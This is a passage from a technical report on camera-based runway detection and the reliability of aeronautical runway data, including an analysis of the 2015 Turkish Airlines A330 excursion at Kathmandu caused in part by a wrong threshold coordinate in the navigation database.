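The software matched small, distinctive patterns in each video frame with patterns in the reference pictures. It rejected matches that would require an impossible change of perspective, such as a mirrored scene. It then used Bayes' rule to turn the remaining matches into a probability for each location, starting from equal probabilities for all locations.

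The software identified the correct runway with a posterior probability above 90% in all the weather and lighting conditions, though not in every frame. In one foggy video from South Hill, Virginia, it gave a strong identification for only about 20% of the approach. Enhancing the contrast raised this to about 70%.

These results are weaker than they sound because the reference pictures included frames from the same videos. A more realistic test uses pictures from one flight to identify the runway on another. Two clear daytime flights to the same runway at Hampton matched each other strongly, but neither matched a foggy flight there. At Cedar Rapids, Iowa, daytime recordings did not match nighttime ones. Moore and colleagues call their conclusions about matching between flights tentative because they had few repeated approaches.

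The nine runways included one at Fairmont and one at Clarksburg, West Virginia, which pilots had confused at night. The software distinguished the two, but its reference pictures came from the same videos. The set contained no parallel runways. With locations a nautical mile apart, the method might warn of an approach to the wrong airport, but it could not detect a 30 m map error.

Stored pictures would be independent of both GNSS and published coordinates, but unlike coordinates, they depend on how the runway looks. According to Moore and colleagues, a picture database would need images for different times of day and seasons, for wet and dry pavement, and for each type of camera, and would need updating after major construction. Schubert and colleagues add that computing time grows in proportion to the size of the database, although a roughly correct navigation system could limit the search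 to nearby airports.

### Airbus's Vision Landing Application

Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes a more recent attempt to provide "an additional and independent positioning source" for pilots or for the aircraft itself. The Vision Landing Application, which Airbus presented at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris in June 2026, uses AI to analyse runway features in real time from onboard cameras. It could allow automatic landings at airports without advanced ground equipment, and Airbus also wants vision-based landing to work where GNSS is unavailable.

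Airbus says the landing application is still in the research phase and far from commercial certification. It draws on several earlier projects, including DragonFly, which began in 2020 and covered automated emergency operations and poor weather. A related project, Optimate, is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft. Airbus gives no accuracy figures for the application and does not describe a cross-check against the navigation system.

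Airbus also does not mention an airport map or runway database. The application must get its scale from unmentioned runway data, an assumed marking size or another sensor. Klushyn and colleagues' Airbus system uses surveyed corner positions, but Airbus does not say whether the demonstrator does too. If so, the camera's position would not depend on satellite signals but would still depend on the runway database.

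## The 2015 Kathmandu landing and the risk of wrong or outdated runway data

On 4 March 2015, an Airbus A330 touched down at Kathmandu with its left wheels on the grass beside the runway. Its satellite navigation was accurate, but its navigation database had the wrong position for the runway threshold. Camera systems that use a map rely on the same kind of stored coordinates, though this aircraft had no runway-detecting camera.

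Turkish Airlines flight 726 carried 224 passengers and 11 crew from Istanbul. One passenger was slightly injured while leaving the aircraft. The final report, the Nepalese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Investigation of Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC, A330-303, at TIA* (2015), includes a detailed history of the coordinates.

### A threshold that existed only on paper

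Nepal's civil aviation authority planned to move the threshold of runway 02 north by 120 m as part of a runway extension. It published the new coordinates in advance.

| | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in use | 27°41′02.007″ N | 85°21′12.215″ E |
| Planned threshold | 27°41′06″ N | 85°21′13″ E |

The planned position was about 26 m left of the runway's centreline. The runway is 150 feet (45.7 m) wide, so this "threshold" lay about 3 m outside its left edge.

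The commission points out that the authority gave the new coordinates only to a whole second, but rounding alone cannot explain the error. The two positions in the table fit a 26 m offset if the runway points about 22° east of north. A point 120 m along that runway would be at 5.62 seconds of latitude and 13.86 seconds of longitude. Correct rounding gives 6 and 14, a position within a metre of the centreline. The published longitude of 13 seconds looks as if someone dropped the decimals instead of rounding.

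Comparing bearings could have caught the mistake. A line from the planned threshold to the opposite end of the runway is 0.5° off the runway's true direction, about 50 times the tolerance in ICAO's data catalogue.

| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The authority publishes the planned threshold, effective 5 February |
| 29 January | It reissues the notice to correct other errors, with the same coordinates |
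| 4 February | It suspends the change until 4 March, after the cut-off for the next database |
| 5 February | Databases with the planned threshold come into use |
| 1 March | The authority extends the suspension to April |
| 2 March | Another Turkish Airlines crew reports being high and to the left of the runway |
| 4 March | Flight 726 lands partly off the runway |
| 1 April | The authority withdraws the change, without ever having moved the threshold |

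The crew on 2 March had noted that every navigation reading was correct at the minimum height, where pilots must see the runway or its lights to continue. Both errors they saw are in the direction the wrong threshold would cause. The commission concluded that the airline would have discovered the bad data if it had received and processed the crew's report in time.

The crew of flight 726 knew about the suspension, so they used a minimum visibility of 900 m instead of the 1,500 m on the chart for the planned threshold. But neither they nor the airline knew that the planned threshold was still in the aircraft's database.

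### How the investigators ranked the causes

The crew abandoned their first approach because they could not see the runway. Before the second, controllers reported a visibility of 3,000 m, with 1,000 m to the south-east. Fog then thickened, and visibility was 200 m at the time of the accident. The pilots continued below the minimum height without seeing the runway. They kept the autopilot on until 14 feet above the ground, although this type of approach requires pilots to fly the last part by hand.

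The right main wheels touched down 21.6 m left of the centreline and the left main wheels 32.1 m left of it. The midpoint is 26.9 m, within a metre of the database error, so the autopilot had followed the stored path very accurately.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission named the decision to continue without adequate visual reference as the probable cause. It listed the worsening weather and the crew's probable fixation on landing at Kathmandu as contributing factors. It discussed the coordinates in its findings and recommendations but did not include them among the causes. ICAO's *Lessons Learned Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC*, a set of slides from a later regional meeting, lists the incorrect coordinates as a major contributing factor.

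In support of the commission's ranking, the airline had used the wrong coordinates since 5 February, and pilots who could see the runway would have steered back to it. However, the wheel marks suggest that with correct coordinates the same autopilot would have touched down near the centreline, even in the fog. Leaving the database out of the causes understates its role. The database matters even more for an autonomous aircraft, which has no pilot to steer it back to the runway.

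In *Investigative report indicates attempt to cover-up Turkish airlines crash-landing*, published in the Nepalese press, Pokhrel accused the investigators of sloppiness. But the published coordinates and the wheel marks are separate pieces of evidence, and they agree.

### What a camera would have done with the same error

This thought experiment assumes that the air is clear and that the A330 has the camera from the running example, with a focal length of 5,000 pixels. The stored threshold is 26 m too far left and 122 m too far forward along the runway.

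At 3,700 m from the real threshold, the prediction would be 35 pixels too far left and 9 pixels too high. The search gate in the earlier example extends 137 pixels to each side, so it would accept the real runway and the error would go unnoticed. A more accurate navigation system makes the gate narrower. With a sideways error of 3 m instead of 10 m, the gate would exclude the real threshold once the aircraft was within about 930 m of it. An empty gate would be a useful warning only if the system did not continue towards the stored position.

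A pose calculated from the mapped corners would hardly reveal the error either. The stored runway would be 4% too short, which leaves a residual of about 0.4, well below the alarm threshold of 4.8. Camera guidance would still lead the aircraft to the real runway, because the computed position and the stored flight path would share the error. But if guidance switched back to GNSS, the aircraft would move 26 m to the left.

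With the accuracies assumed earlier, the cross-check between camera and GNSS would have only about an 8% chance of raising an alarm for a 26 m sideways difference. But if the software calculated the runway's direction from its two thresholds, the stored runway would be turned by 0.5°. The difference would then grow to 59 m at 3,700 m, which would almost certainly raise an alarm.

Distance along the runway becomes a better check as the aircraft gets closer. At 3,700 m, the camera's distance estimate is too uncertain for a difference of about 120 m to prove much. A difference of that size would almost certainly raise an alarm at 1,500 m, which is roughly where flight 726 reached its minimum height, about 100 m above the threshold.

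None of this would have worked in the fog. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of Nepal (2020), the approach lights start 870 m before the threshold. If they started there in 2015, the nearest light was about 650 m away when the aircraft was at the minimum height, more than three times the visibility. The threshold would have come within 200 m only when the aircraft was about 32 m up. Both threshold corners would have been in the image for about a second before the right-hand one left the frame, and the far end of the runway would never have appeared. Bright lights can be visible a little farther than the reported visibility, but not far enough to change the result.

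In those conditions, the correct output would have been that no runway was visible to the camera. A camera could have helped more on the clear-weather flights of the previous four weeks, by measuring the error when it posed no danger to the aircraft.

### The 28-day cycle and the notices between cycles

Aviation authorities coordinate changes through AIRAC, a system of common effective dates 28 days apart. States publish permanent changes ahead of an effective date, suppliers build a new database, and airlines load it. A state can issue a supplement to its official publication for temporary changes, and it issues a NOTAM, a short text notice to pilots, for urgent ones.

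Suppliers need time to process the data, so each cycle has a cut-off. The notice suspending the Kathmandu change came the day before the change took effect. The databases were already finished by then, so the only remedy was to tell crews.

Each database also has an expiry date, but it can be wrong before that date. Flight 726's database was still current, on the last day of its cycle. An expired database is still right for every runway that has not changed.

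The runway may also change before or after the planned effective date. If construction is late, the new database describes a threshold that does not exist yet, and if workers finish early, the old database describes one that no longer exists. In both cases, camera images of the runway would not match the database, even though everyone had followed the publication rules.

Temporary changes can remain in force through many database cycles. In September 2025, Lufthansa Systems' *Navigation Database Addendum* (2025) still warned of a temporary 750 m displacement of the runway 12 threshold at Bangoka airport in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, based on a supplement from January 2024. The stored approaches did not lead to the landing threshold, and the company told crews not to use their vertical guidance. A path aimed 300 m beyond the old threshold would reach the ground 450 m before the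 temporary one.

### Four ways for runway data to be wrong

Data can be wrong at the source, as with the sideways offset at Kathmandu. Suppliers who copy the state's value all copy the error, so comparing their databases does not reveal it. The problem is much wider in China, whose international publication gives inaccurate coordinates for airport reference points, according to *Inaccuracies in Chinese ARP and Runway Data* (2026), a bulletin from the data supplier NAVBLUE. For runway thresholds there, NAVBLUE now produces and validates its own data with a guaranteed accuracy of 30 m, while ICAO's catalogue requires 1 m. A sideways error of 30 m moves the predicted threshold by 41 pixels at 3,700 m and by 300 pixels at 500 m. A search gate for those airports would need to be wider, even though a professional supplier provides the map.

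A supplier can also introduce an error while processing correct data. In *Displaced Lengths 2404 Until Further Notice* (2024), Garmin warned pilots to be cautious at runways affected by an error in its navigation database and promised to correct it in a later cycle. The alert did not apply to the database of another supplier, Jeppesen, which suggests that the fault arose in Garmin's own processing. If a displaced length is wrong, any system that uses it to calculate the runway's near corners would put them in the wrong place along the runway. Comparing data from different suppliers would help catch this kind of error.

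Out-of-date data was correct when published, or at least reflected a real plan. The 120 m threshold displacement at Kathmandu is an example, because the database kept it after the authority had suspended it. The threshold had never moved, so a network using camera images would correctly locate it at its original position, in conflict with the map.

In the last case, the stored value is right but does not match what is painted on the runway. In July 2019, London Stansted was using a temporary displaced threshold on runway 22, with a revised, steeper approach, while workers repaired the normal threshold. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the pilots of an Airbus A321 had not realised they needed the revised approach. They flew the standard one and passed low over the works. If the old threshold stripes were still visible, a camera system's network trained on such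 stripes would probably detect them, and a map with the correct temporary threshold would appear wrong.

Two correct sets of runway coordinates can also differ because they refer to different points. *Tokyo Haneda International Airport problem report #27868*, filed by a user of OurAirports, lists differences of about 40 m to 310 m between Japan's official publication and OurAirports, the open database that Bougacha and colleagues started from. When alex_kok (2026) filed a similar report, *Tokyo Haneda International Airport problem report #27892*, another member explained that the official coordinates were for the ends of the runway, not the thresholds. The US National Geodetic Survey's manual *Runway End, Stopway End, and Displaced Threshold Identification for Surveyors* warns that these points are often not obvious and that even surveyors may not choose the same ones.

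### How large the errors are when someone measures them

The largest comparison, *On the Positional Accuracy of the GoogleEarth® Imagery* (Becek and Ibrahim, 2011), covers 2,045 runways. Becek and Ibrahim took runway-end coordinates from a database built for testing satellite measurements, plotted them in Google Earth, and measured the distance from each point to the runway end visible in the image.

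| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Runways with a difference below 10 m | 195, just under 10% |
| Median difference | 51 m |
| Mean difference | 113 m |
| Largest difference | 1,676 m |

In *On the Positional Accuracy of the Google Earth™ Imagery*, Becek and Ibrahim (2011) treat the database as true and the differences as errors in Google Earth, but the study does not establish this. According to the slides for the talk, the database came "from various sources", so either the database or the imagery could be wrong. Some differences may also come from confusing runway ends with thresholds. The imagery is now more than 15 years old. Bougacha and colleagues compared OurAirports with recent imagery and usually found errors of only a few metres.

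The study still shows that two plausible sources can differ by more than the width of a runway. It did not test the databases on board aircraft, so it does not show how often they are wrong.

Becek and Ibrahim cite an earlier test of the terrain elevation model from the space shuttle's radar mission. At 300 runway points, its errors had a standard deviation of 1.55 m. If they were normally distributed, 95% would be within about 3 m, the accuracy that ICAO requires around airports. But runways are flat and smooth, so the model is probably less accurate on the ridges and wooded slopes that are most likely to block a camera's view.

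Even a reliable error rate would be hard to use in a safety calculation, because landings that share a data error are not independent tests. A random detection error may affect one image, whereas a wrong runway threshold in the data affects every flight to that runway for at least one 28-day cycle. At 20 landings a day, one cycle would include 560 landings with the same error.

### Catching bad data before the approach

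An expiry check is easy to automate and prevents an aircraft's database from falling several update cycles behind unnoticed, but the database used at Kathmandu would have passed it.

Digital notices would help more. Software could match a machine-readable NOTAM with the stored runway and warn the crew or block use of the record. This might have prevented the mistake at Stansted. The Kathmandu error would have been harder to prevent, because the NOTAM cancelled a supplement by its number. The software would have needed a record of which stored coordinates came from that supplement and what the previous ones were. The suspension also came in consecutive notices with end dates, so an aircraft that did not receive the second would have gone back to using the planned threshold.

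Suppliers can also leave out doubtful data. NAVBLUE's *Omitted Notification Bulletin* (2026) lists data for two satellite approaches at a South Korean airport that the company withheld while waiting for the state to answer. A missing value is safer than a wrong one if the landing system detects the gap and does not fall back on an older value.

An independent survey can find errors that processing checks cannot find. ICAO's *WGS-84 and Data Accuracy* (2022) describes a regional task force's proposal that states revalidate coordinates every five years, and sooner after an earthquake, an eruption or major construction. In the United States, surveyors return after construction to check that the work matches the design, according to GPS World's *Surveying on a busy runway*. A post-construction survey would not have helped at Kathmandu, because there was no new threshold to survey. The Civil Aviation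 Authority of Nepal has since issued guidance on checking airport data, *Verify accuracy and Integrity of Aeronautical Data* (2017).

Satellite imagery is cheaper and covers every airport. *Runway Extraction and Improved Mapping from Space Imagery* (2022) trained a neural network to draw airport maps from satellite images, and its output exposed many faulty runway maps. At Aguenar airport in Algeria, the image shows an intersection of five paths that Google's map gets wrong. The study gives no error rate, and its comparisons generally depend on the satellite image being right.

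That assumption is reasonable for airport layout but weaker for absolute position. An image that is 50 m out of place cannot confirm a threshold to within 26 m. If points on the same runway all have the same shift, the image can still show whether a stored threshold is on the centreline. The commission compared the old and planned thresholds on a Google Earth image in this way. But an image taken before a threshold was temporarily displaced will contradict a correct map.

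### Reports from aircraft, and a rule for withdrawing guidance

Garmin asks pilots to report any discrepancy in its database, and the crew at Kathmandu reported one to their airline. Recording the camera's offset from GNSS on every clear approach would automate this check. At Kathmandu, the difference of about 120 m along the runway would have been obvious after one such flight.

The reports have to reach someone who can act on them within days. Reports from different detectors also have to be compared, because aircraft that use the same network may all make the same mistake.

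During an approach, the system needs a limit at which it stops guiding the aircraft, and that limit should be based on how much error the runway allows. Flight 726's main wheels left marks 10.5 m apart, so one set leaves a 45.7 m wide runway when the aircraft is about 17.6 m off the centreline. To catch an error of that size 99.9% of the time, with one false alarm in 100,000 tests, the check would need a combined camera and GNSS standard deviation of about 2.3 m, compared with 8.5 m in the earlier example.

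Few systems are likely to achieve that from a distance, so a practical rule would need several conditions:

- Before the approach, do not use a stored runway if its data has expired or an active notice affects it.
- During the approach, withdraw guidance if the sideways or along-runway difference stays above its limit over several images. Do not restore it on the same approach just because the difference becomes smaller.
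- At the minimum height, withdraw guidance unless the camera has detected the runway without help from the map.
- After landing, keep the runway's record flagged until a person has found the cause.

If guidance is withdrawn, a pilot who can see the runway or has a working ILS can continue the approach. An autonomous aircraft with no other source of guidance would have to go around, which has its own risks, especially near mountains. The first condition could also make the map unavailable for long periods. At Bangoka, it would have done so for at least 20 months unless the supplier had coded the temporary threshold.

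### Why cameras should not correct the map automatically

If a camera places the runway 26 m from its stored position, the aircraft cannot determine from that difference whether the map is wrong. Updating the map would have been correct at Kathmandu, but it would be a mistake where the stored position is right.

In the earlier formula for the cross-check, $\Delta = m - d - g$, the letters stand for the sideways errors of the stored runway, the detector and GNSS. An automatic correction would change the stored position by just enough to remove the difference, which makes the new map error

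$$m_{\text{new}} = m - \Delta = d + g.$$

The next comparison would then show no difference, whatever had caused the original one. If the detector had mistaken a taxiway 100 m to the right for the runway, the map would now place the runway on that taxiway, and every later check would pass. If the GNSS position was false, the map would still be wrong after the interference ended, and sharing the correction would spread the error to aircraft that had never received the false signal.

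For their simulator, Zhu and colleagues state the general principle that an integrity test needs a reference independent of the navigation result under test. A map rewritten from camera data no longer meets this condition.

Temporary changes cause another problem, because a camera image may show where the painted markings are but not which part of the runway the airport has closed. At a runway like the one at Stansted, a camera that recognised the old stripes would move the stored threshold back to the area where people were working.

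A new threshold would also affect more than the camera, because procedure designers use the same coordinates to keep the flight path clear of obstacles, and crews rely on the published landing distance. If one aircraft moved its threshold, its approach path and landing distance would no longer match its map.

The camera system can safely withdraw its own guidance, record the measurements and send them to the supplier with the images. The airport or a surveyor can then find out whether the map, the detector or the GNSS position was wrong. If the map was wrong, the correction can go through the normal data process, so every aircraft gets the same value and a record of its source.
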